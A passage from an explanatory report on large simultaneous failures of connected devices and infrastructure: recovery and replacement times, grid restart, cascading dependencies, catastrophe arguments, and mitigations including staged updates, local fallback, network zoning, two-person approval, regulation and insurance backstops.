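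| Repair | What sets the pace | Rough time for a large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | How many devices can reconnect at once | Minutes to hours |
| Remote repair | How quickly engineers find and test a fix | Hours to days |
| Visit to each device | The number of technicians | Weeks to months |
| Replacement | Factory output and shipping | Months to years |

If 10 million devices restart and their servers can handle 5,000 logins a second, all of them can be back online in just over half an hour. If each device instead needs a visit, and 2,000 technicians can each repair ten a day, one million devices would take 50 days and 10 million would take 500. Repairs would take much less time if owners could do them themselves, as many of CrowdStrike's customers did.

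Replacement would take longest. Factories installed 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and at that rate replacing all 5 million would take about eight years. Installations rose by 11% that year, IFR reports, and if they kept growing that fast, replacement would take a little over six years. Robot manufacturers might increase production faster in an emergency, but they also use robots in their own factories and would have lost those too.

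A loss of one robot in ten is more plausible. Replacing those 500,000 robots would take ten months if every new robot went to a factory that had lost one. But the number in use grew by only about 400,000 in 2025, so roughly 200,000 of the new robots replaced old ones. If robots continued to wear out at that rate, only 400,000 a year would be left to make up the loss, and recovery would take 15 months.

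If one region lost its robots, the time needed to replace them would depend heavily on trade. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to The Robot Report. At that rate, replacing its stock of about 2 million would take almost seven years. If foreign companies couldn't deliver and Chinese manufacturers could sell no more robots per year than they did in 2024, when they supplied 57% of installations, it would take nearly twelve years.

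These estimates are for robots beyond repair. Malicious software is more likely to erase a robot's controller than to destroy its arm, and a technician might only have to reinstall the program or swap a circuit board. Factories would also repair their most important production lines first, so output would recover faster than the number of working robots.

The most worrying replacement times are for the large transformers that connect power stations and cities to the high-voltage grid. ITU puts the wait for a single order at 12 to 18 months and says there is no strategic reserve. Factories build several transformers at once, so replacing ten wouldn't take ten times as long, but hundreds of orders on the same day would create a long queue.

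A severe solar storm might not destroy that many. In 2012 NERC, which sets reliability rules for North American grids, concluded that the most likely worst case was a voltage collapse, which operators could reverse within hours or days. The 1989 storm fits this view. It blacked out Quebec, but most of the six million people affected had power again after about nine hours.

### When every repair waits for another

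All these times apply only if technicians have electricity, telephones and fuel. After a very large failure, each of these can depend on the others. Power companies need communication links to coordinate a restart. Mobile masts need electricity, or fuel for their generators. Fuel depots need electricity to run their pumps, and tanker drivers need a way to find out where to go. The staff who could solve these problems also need transport, food and medicine, and may have families to look after.

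Services caught in this kind of loop can still recover, because most of them have some reserves, but the reserves may run out before recovery is complete. Suppose engineers need 20 hours to restart a grid when they can communicate, and work a quarter as fast when they can't. If the telephones have 24 hours of backup power, the blackout lasts 20 hours. If they have only 8 hours, engineers finish 40% of the work before the telephones fail. The remaining 12 hours of work then takes 48 hours, and the blackout lasts 56.

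Restarting a grid from zero is difficult even with working telephones. Most power stations can't start alone, because their pumps, fans and control systems need electricity. Engineers begin with one that can, often a hydroelectric plant with its own batteries or a small diesel generator. They then send its power along a line to start a larger station. A line carrying little power raises the voltage, as happened in Spain before the 2025 blackout, so engineers also need equipment to hold the voltage down.

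They then reconnect customers in small blocks. A restored section with 500 MW of generators might store 2.5 gigawatt-seconds of rotational energy. By the formula for a sudden shortage of power, reconnecting 100 MW at once would initially lower its frequency by

50 × 0.1 / (2 × 2.5) = 1 Hz per second.

The same 100 MW would lower the frequency of the whole continental European grid by less than 0.002 Hz per second. Each block can also draw more power than it did before the blackout, because all the refrigerators and heaters start together after being off for hours.

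Once several sections are stable, engineers match their frequency and voltage and join them. The switches in substations run on batteries that usually last only hours. If the restart takes longer than that, crews have to drive to the substations, which is harder without traffic lights, phones or fuel.

Spain and Portugal took about 12 to 16 hours to restore power, with help from their neighbours. In a worldwide blackout, no grid could get help from a neighbour. But each grid has its own engineers, so dozens could restart at the same time, and a blackout on five continents wouldn't have to last five times as long as a blackout on one. Delays would be worst where the grids all needed the same few things, such as spare transformers or one manufacturer's specialists.

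A shortage of repair ships can already prolong submarine cable outages. A volcanic eruption in January 2022 cut Tonga's only international cable, and the nearest repair ship was more than 4,200 kilometres away. ITU reports that Tonga lost its connection for five weeks and that the cable between its islands took 18 months to repair. A few ships were enough because Tonga is a small country, but if earthquakes or saboteurs cut cables in several oceans, some countries would have to wait for a ship.

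### Arguments that the worst case is possible

The ITU report says a "digital pandemic", meaning a large, escalating failure of digital systems, is plausible. Its scenarios cover a solar storm, a heatwave and a break in several submarine cables. The report describes them as illustrations, not predictions, and says the real effects could be very different. Because the scenarios start with natural hazards, they don't show that a fault in connected devices could do the same damage.

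ITU also says that up to 89% of digital disruptions from natural hazards come from secondary effects, and that disruptions can affect up to ten times as many people as the hazard itself. Both figures are maximums from a study covering storms and floods. They are also compatible with the short cascades in European incident records, because one flooded substation can cut off phone service to a whole city in a single step.

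The usual reply is that people would improvise, as staff at Chernobyl did when they measured radiation by hand after NotPetya. The ITU team doubts that this would work for long on a large scale, because hospitals, banks and shops have lost the skills and equipment for working on paper. Aviation is an exception, because pilots are specially trained to fly without satellite navigation. Both views may be right. Staff can often keep the most urgent work going for a few days, but manual work is not a full substitute for computers if, for example, a hospital can treat only a tenth of its usual patients.

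*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) goes much further and considers the end of civilisation. It describes a virus with limited AI abilities that adapts to many kinds of hardware. Turchin and Denkenberger think the virus wouldn't cause extinction if it hit only one area, such as infrastructure, but could cause a global catastrophe if it reached almost every computer and its makers had designed it to do as much harm as possible. They also imagine a future in which one AI system runs the world's infrastructure and then halts, stopping everything it controls.

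That last scenario assumes a single control plane for all devices, but today's devices depend on thousands of separate ones. Turchin and Denkenberger consider such a halt improbable and leave the relative likelihood of their scenarios to future work. They also point out that security companies could adapt to smarter viruses if these appeared gradually, and that people could switch off the most vulnerable systems. Switching systems off is itself disruptive, though, as the long closure at Jaguar Land Rover showed.

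For Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, no single technology has to be dangerous. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, society will become so fragile that a shock large enough for complete collapse is almost certain. The simplest version of the argument is a system that needs all its parts. If part *i* fails with probability Fᵢ, and failures are independent, the whole system fails with probability

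1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ).

A system that needs all of its 100 parts, each with a 0.1% chance of failing, has about a 10% chance of failing. With 1,000 parts, the chance is 63%. Manheim gives the example of a farm, which once needed a family, a blacksmith and some animals, and could borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and a distant server that controls when to water the maize. Many farms use the same services, so a failure may affect a farm and its neighbours on the same day.

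The formula leaves out substitutes. If every part has an independent backup that is just as reliable, the chance that a part and its backup both fail is one in a million, and the 1,000-part system fails only 0.1% of the time. Manheim accepts that computer networks avoid this fragility because engineers designed them to, but warns that the engineers planned for the faults they expected. Manheim thinks the danger is probably not yet critical. The hypothesis would be wrong if new technology began to favour robustness in every critical system, if resources became so plentiful that backups were easy to provide, or if hidden weaknesses became easy to find. AI tools that find software flaws could help reveal such weaknesses.

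Research on the loss of industry gives the best idea of the human consequences. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how crop yields would change if the world lost its electrical infrastructure. Yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Once those supplies ran out, the losses would grow to between 35% and 48%. Much of today's harvest feeds animals, so people could make up part of the loss by eating those crops, but somebody would have to transport the food without the usual fuel, trucks and payment systems.

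Society can adapt to some very large losses. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could feed itself without outdoor crops or foreign trade. Large food reserves would give the country time to build other kinds of food production, and it could perhaps keep most of its industry running. However, the study assumes that the disaster affects only agriculture. A long shutdown of connected machines would damage the industry needed to adapt.

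### Disruption, mass death and permanent collapse

Predicting the end of civilisation requires different premises from predicting a serious disruption, but people who discuss the worst case often treat the first as a natural result of the second.

A widely shared fault that is slow to repair is enough to cause severe disruption. *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats* (2024) offers a useful threshold, which is an event that makes every member of a large group live or work differently for a month or more. It focuses on events that might happen every few decades. No failure of connected devices has reached this threshold on several continents, but the record is short and the number of devices is growing. Most digital damage is reversible, so the failure would have to be of the less common kind that leaves devices unable to accept a remote repair.

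Even a worldwide shutdown lasting months would cause mass death only if people lost food, clean water, heating or medical care for long enough and couldn't find substitutes. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) suggests the death of 10% of humanity, more than 800 million people, as a rough marker for a global catastrophe.

The longest recent blackout in a modern economy, in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017, was far less deadly than that. Restoring power to nearly everyone took about eleven months. An official estimate put the excess deaths at 2,975, or about 0.09% of the population, and the storm itself caused some of them. But Puerto Rico received supplies and repair crews from the mainland. In a worldwide shutdown, no unaffected region could send help, so the death rate could be much higher. A failure that lasted through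 a planting season would be especially dangerous, because food would remain scarce after the power came back.

Permanent collapse means that the survivors never rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that a failure to recover by some chosen date doesn't establish this. Anyone who predicts permanent collapse has to explain why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed. One possible reason is a loss of coordination, in which people still have the necessary equipment and knowledge but can't organise to use them. That could delay recovery for years, but it is much harder to see why it would last forever, since local groups could still repair machines, grow food and reconnect with their neighbours.

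The chance of the worst outcome is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a severe worldwide shutdown in the next decade, a 5% chance that such a shutdown kills a tenth of humanity, and a 5% chance that civilisation then never recovers. The chance of permanent collapse by this route is

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00005,

or one in 20,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates for any of them. Incident records say something about the first, while famines and long blackouts are a rough guide to the second. For the third there is almost no evidence, because no modern global civilisation has ever collapsed.

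## What would make such a failure smaller or rarer?

Companies already have ways to limit mass failures, and each works better against some causes than others. For example, releasing updates in stages reduces the damage from a faulty update but doesn't help a device whose cloud service has disappeared. Some of the measures interfere with each other.

### Updates in stages

A company can send an update to a few devices first and check that they still work before sending it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of computers first in July 2024 and caught the fault before going further, about 85,000 computers might have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

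Before that failure, customers couldn't control when such files arrived, so Windows machines running Falcon installed this one immediately, according to iTnews' *CrowdStrike promises more testing of security content updates*. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, collecting data before each expansion. It can withdraw a rule that causes problems, and customers can choose where and when to install new ones.

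When a company releases an update in stages, the wait between stages matters as much as the size of the first group. Suppose a company sends an update to 1% of a million devices immediately, to 10% after one day and to the rest after three days.

| When the company notices the fault and stops the update | Devices that have received it |
|---|---|
| During the first day | 10,000 |
| On the second or third day | 100,000 |
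| Later | 1,000,000 |

A device that can't start can't send an error report, so the company has to watch for devices that stop reporting. The first group to get an update should resemble the rest of the fleet, or a fault that affects only old hardware may not appear until the last stage. Staging will still miss some faults. The mismatch in CrowdStrike's program did no harm for five months, so a staged release of the program in February would not have revealed it.

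Some devices keep the previous software in a second part of their memory and return to it if the new version doesn't start. This needs extra storage, and it can't help a car whose new software starts normally but cuts power on the road.

Staged release is hardest to justify for urgent security fixes, because devices waiting for the fix remain open to attack. Suppose one update in a thousand contains a fatal fault that shows within minutes. Sending each update to a million devices at once then destroys 1,000 devices per update on average, and starting with a first group of 1% cuts this to 10. But if attackers hijack 0.1% of unprotected devices a day, they gain about 2,800 devices during a three-day staged release, so the delay does more harm than it prevents. Updating the first 1%, waiting an hour and then updating the rest is far better than either approach, since attackers gain only about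 40 devices and faulty updates still destroy only 10 on average.

The averages understate the value of stages, because the average of 1,000 lost devices comes from a rare event in which a company loses its whole fleet at once. Hijacked devices often keep working, but a company that loses its whole fleet may need months to repair it.

This conflict could soon become a legal question. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products and software, will require manufacturers to distribute available security updates "without delay". A regulator might object to a week-long release, but probably not to an hour-long test. The Act also lets manufacturers, in justified cases, keep the details of a flaw private until users have had a chance to install the fix, which makes a slower release less risky.

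### Devices that work without the cloud

A cloud outage does much less harm if devices can do their main job alone, as Enercon's wind turbines did during the Viasat attack. A device with good local fallback keeps its last settings, responds to its own buttons and can restart without a connection. If it can't continue safely, as with some vehicles, it stops somewhere harmless.

Devices also need to stagger their reconnections after an outage. If 10 million devices try to log in during the same second, they may overload the service that has just recovered. If each device instead waits a random time of up to an hour, the service receives about 2,800 logins a second.

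Local fallback means paying for memory, processors and testing, and it can weaken security. Suppose an office door lock stores a list of authorised staff so that it can work offline for a week. If the company dismisses an employee during an outage, that person's card may still open the door for several days. A shorter limit would improve security but lock everyone out sooner.

A fallback can also cause a failure if many devices use it at once, as could have happened under Germany's old rule for solar inverters. It may be acceptable for one robotaxi to stop in a traffic lane but dangerous for a hundred to do so. Engineers therefore need to test what happens when the whole fleet falls back at once.

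### Separate networks and a second approval

Dividing a network into zones limits how far malicious code can spread. If 1,000 machines share one open network, malicious code on one of them can try to reach the other 999. If the same machines are split into 20 closed zones of 50, it can try to reach only 49. The industrial security standard IEC 62443 uses this principle, with controlled connections between zones. The private mobile network through which attackers reached a small Polish heating plant in 2025 had no such zones.

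Zones are hard to keep separate because companies want data to move between them. Factories send production figures to the office, and technicians carry laptops from one line to the next. At TSMC, the virus came in on a new machine. Separate zones may also share a login service, and an attacker who controls it may be able to enter all of them.

Splitting a fleet among several control planes limits how many devices a stolen account or a wrong command can affect. With ten control planes of equal size, an account on one of them can reach at most 100,000 of a million devices. The operator then has ten systems to secure and update, and the split helps little if all ten run the same flawed software or accept the same administrator's password.

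Restricting what each administrator can do is a cheaper option. A week after the attack on the medical equipment company Stryker, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to limit which actions an account can take and which devices it can affect. It also recommended requiring a second administrator's account to approve actions such as erasing devices. American Banker's *Iran-linked cyberattack prompts Microsoft Intune warnings* notes that without this second approval, a single stolen account can start a mass erasure.

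The law firm Alston & Bird says a second approval addresses some of the activity in the Stryker attack, which implies it doesn't address all of it. An attacker might steal two accounts, or use one stolen account to give another the power to approve requests. CISA therefore recommends a second approval for changes to administrators' permissions too. A hurried colleague may also approve a request without reading it.

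An automatic limit on how quickly devices can be erased works even when no one is paying attention. The Stryker attackers reportedly erased nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. With a limit of 500 an hour, they would have erased at most 1,500. A company that legitimately needs to erase more could ask for an exception.

Two-person approval is harder to apply to commands that stop a fleet, because a fleet sometimes has to stop quickly. If a new driving model starts to ignore red lights, people could die while one manager waits for a second to approve the stop. An operator could let one person halt an update or tell cars to finish their trips and park, but require two people to immobilise every car where it stands.

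### Different software

Using a variety of products reduces the number of devices that share a flaw. This works best when one product can take over from another, as when a household has a mobile phone on a different network from its home internet.

Programs developed independently can still fail together. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed together much more often than they would have by chance, partly because different programmers made mistakes on the same difficult cases. The experiments on AI models that miss the same objects show a similar pattern.

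Diversity also makes maintenance more expensive. A company with four versions of its firmware has to test every fix on all four, and attackers can exploit the version it repairs last. For a small manufacturer, one well-maintained version may be safer than four neglected ones.

Some kinds of diversity are easy to add. A manufacturer could divide its devices into twelve equal groups whose certificates expire in different months. If staff forgot to renew them, the first expiry would stop one-twelfth of the fleet, and staff would have a month to renew the other certificates before the next group stopped. Two backup servers could get the time from different sources or install updates on different days.

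### Repair and operation by hand

Manual operation can make a loss of service much shorter, though it doesn't prevent the failure. In December 2015, hackers used the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies to cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours, although the remote controls took much longer to repair.

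Sending crews to substations works only with enough trained people. Suppose a company has 500 substations and each needs two hours of a crew's time, including travel. Fifty crews could visit them all in 20 hours, but ten would need more than four days. Companies often reduce their field staff after installing remote controls, because those workers have little to do on ordinary days.

Spare parts have a similar limit. A stock equal to 2% of a million-device fleet is 20,000 units. That is enough to replace every lost device if a bad update destroys a first group of 10,000, but only one in fifty if it destroys the whole fleet. A modest stock of spares is therefore much more useful when updates are staged.

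Staff also need to practise, because untested instructions may be out of date or stored only on a server that has failed. One day of practice a year takes less than half a percent of an employee's working time. The exercise should include switching off the ordinary phones and login system, because staff may have neither in a real failure.

A manual switch adds another way to interfere with a device, but a person has to stand beside the device to use it. An attacker can therefore reach far fewer devices with manual switches than with a command that works on a million at once.

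### What the law requires

Most laws on connected products regulate one product at a time. A few provisions deal with faults that many products share.

| Rules | Main target | Many devices failing together? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products and software | Partly, mainly through reporting and optional studies of shared software |
| UN R155 and R156 | Vehicle cybersecurity and updates | Indirectly, through checks on each vehicle type |
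| UK product security law | Consumer devices | Indirectly, by banning shared default passwords |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Chinese and Russian technology in cars | Yes, but only for one possible cause |

The Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest of these. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline, the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027. Products sold before then fall under most of its requirements only if the manufacturer later modifies them substantially, so devices already in people's homes could remain outside those requirements for years. The Act also doesn't cover vehicles that must meet the EU's type-approval rules on cybersecurity.

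The EU Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules already apply to older products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that they must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. For an exploited flaw, they must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

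Manufacturers seem to have to report accidents as well as attacks, because the first report must state whether they suspect a malicious act. A faulty update that disabled important functions in Europe could therefore require a report. However, an incident is defined as severe by its effect on a product's security, not by the number of devices that failed.

From 2027, a product will have to protect its essential functions even after an incident, where applicable, and limit the harm it does to other devices and networks. These provisions come close to requiring local fallback, but much depends on the technical standards. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first standard, published in November 2026, also covers cloud functions such as the remote management of a smart lock. More than 30 standards are in preparation,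 and the Commission expects some of them on 30 October 2027, only six weeks before manufacturers must comply.

The Act also requires each manufacturer to keep a list of the software components in its products. Regulators may collect these lists to study how much Europe depends on particular components, which could reveal a monoculture that no single manufacturer can see. But the study is optional, and the lists need to include only top-level components, so they could omit a flawed library that is used inside another library.

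Scale is also a factor in how the Act classifies products. A product can face stricter checks if it could disrupt or damage a large number of others, and the stricter list includes operating systems, routers and antivirus software. Even so, the Act focuses on the design of each product. *Understanding the regulatory approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* describes product safety as one of the law's three foundations. A manufacturer could meet every requirement and still control 10 million devices from one server.

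Old devices are another weak point. The Act normally requires manufacturers to provide security fixes for at least five years, and longer if users can expect the product to last longer. A company that closes has to warn regulators and, as far as possible, its users, but the Act doesn't require another company to take over the updates.

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from UNECE, the United Nations body that hosts the agreement on vehicle rules, requires vehicle manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks from a model's development until its last vehicles leave the road. Manufacturers have to monitor cars after sale and consider risks from suppliers and outside systems. The threats listed in the regulation include misuse of central servers and interference with updates, according to *UN R155*, a summary by the vehicle-security company VicOne.

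R155 therefore covers the control plane, but regulators approve one vehicle type at a time. Two carmakers using the same flawed component could both get approval. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. In September 2026, UN experts were considering proposals to approve components separately, GlobalAutoRegs reports. That might make shared parts easier to track, but one mistaken approval could then affect many brands.

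UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (R156, 2021) requires manufacturers to record which systems each software update may affect and to confirm that the update has passed its tests. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, lists a further requirement that a car be able to restore its previous software if an over-the-air update fails. This may not help if an update installs correctly but causes trouble later. R156 also doesn't require carmakers to release updates in stages.

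In the EU, R155 has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024. R156 has applied to all new types since July 2024. It has also covered new vehicles of older types since July 2026 if their manufacturers use updates to change approved features.

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to consumer devices since April 2024. It bans default passwords that are the same on every device or easy to guess. It also requires manufacturers to accept reports of flaws and publish how long they will provide security updates, though it sets no minimum period. The password rule addresses the weakness that let Mirai hijack hundreds of thousands of devices, but the law does nothing about a bad update or a failed cloud service. It exempts smart meters and car chargers, which have their own rules.

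The United States doesn't apply R155 or R156, and its carmakers certify their own vehicles. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bans passenger cars with certain connectivity or automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on connectivity hardware follows in model year 2030. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who announced the proposed rule, warned that a foreign adversary could stop or take control of all its cars in the country at once.

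The US rule is the only one of these aimed directly at a simultaneous failure, but it restricts only who can supply the technology. An American company could still send a faulty update to every car it has sold. The ban might even make the remaining cars more alike if carmakers replace the excluded suppliers with the same few competitors. Lithuania's law on remote control of solar plants also focuses on suppliers, while the newer robotaxi rules deal more with stopped vehicles.

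### Gangu's proposals

In 2018 Gangu proposed measures modelled on preparation for natural disasters. Companies would write recovery plans and build early-warning systems, insurers would offer new cover with public support, and governments would agree international rules.

Recovery plans are the most clearly useful measure. Gangu advised companies to identify their riskiest devices, add backups and prepare to switch to manual control. Later incidents support this advice, but the Jaguar Land Rover closure shows that a plan that covers only one company isn't enough. A better plan would also settle how suppliers get paid while their customer is closed.

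Gangu compared early warning to a tsunami alert. A tsunami can take hours to cross an ocean, but the faulty CrowdStrike file was available for only 78 minutes before the company withdrew it. The EU's 24-hour reports would arrive too late to stop a similar failure. They could help with slower ones, such as the Philips lighting hub problems, which unfolded over weeks. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties have begun, but it is too soon to know how quickly the warnings reach other companies.

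Some date errors give early warning because they appear first where the date changes first. On the 2024 leap day, fuel terminals failed in New Zealand, where the date begins 13 hours earlier than in Britain. A company running the same software in Europe could have used those hours to prepare. The 2038 clock limit won't give such a warning, because it doesn't depend on the local date.

Gangu argued that insurers have too little capital to cover a global device disaster. American property and casualty insurers had about $700 billion at the time, which also had to cover storms, fires and car crashes. A $3.5 trillion loss, as in the Lloyd's payments scenario, would be five times that sum, although insurers would owe only part of it. Past losses have been far smaller. The cyber catastrophes in Johansmeyer's catalogue cost an average of about $13 billion a year.

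Insurers have limited their exposure mainly through exclusions. Many cyber policies don't cover failures of the power grid or the internet. Since 2023, Lloyd's has also required its insurers to exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. The largest losses would therefore fall on the victims, or on governments that chose to help them.

A public backstop would commit a government in advance to paying part of any losses above a certain level. The United States has one for terrorism, under which insurers and the government together pay up to $100 billion a year. It can cover some cyberattacks, but only if officials certify them as terrorism, so a faulty update wouldn't qualify. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, called for a study of whether cyber losses need a federal insurance response, and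 the 2023 national cybersecurity strategy promised to explore one. The country still has no backstop designed for cyber catastrophes.

Supporters argue that a backstop would let insurers sell more cover and would work faster than emergency aid. Critics worry that companies would take fewer precautions if taxpayers covered the worst losses, and they say nobody knows what to charge for covering such a rare event. A government could reduce the first problem by covering only companies that release updates in stages and test their devices offline. A backstop would do more to prevent bankruptcies than to restart machines, because money can't shorten the wait for a transformer or immediately produce a trained technician.

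International rules are the least developed. Gangu called for guidelines on trust and ethics in AI, but these would not have prevented the Chromecast certificate from expiring or the CrowdStrike error. R155 and R156 are closer to what is needed because many countries apply the same technical requirements, but both regulations cover only vehicles.

In its 2026 report, ITU asks governments to treat accidental digital failures as a core risk and to cooperate on procedures that work without computers. ITU's *Outcome document session 408* recommends regular stress tests across borders and sectors, with named crisis coordinators and agreed thresholds for action. No country has to follow these recommendations. A joint test could be valuable even if only a few countries took part, since it might show that their emergency plans all rely on the same cloud company or the same spare transformers.
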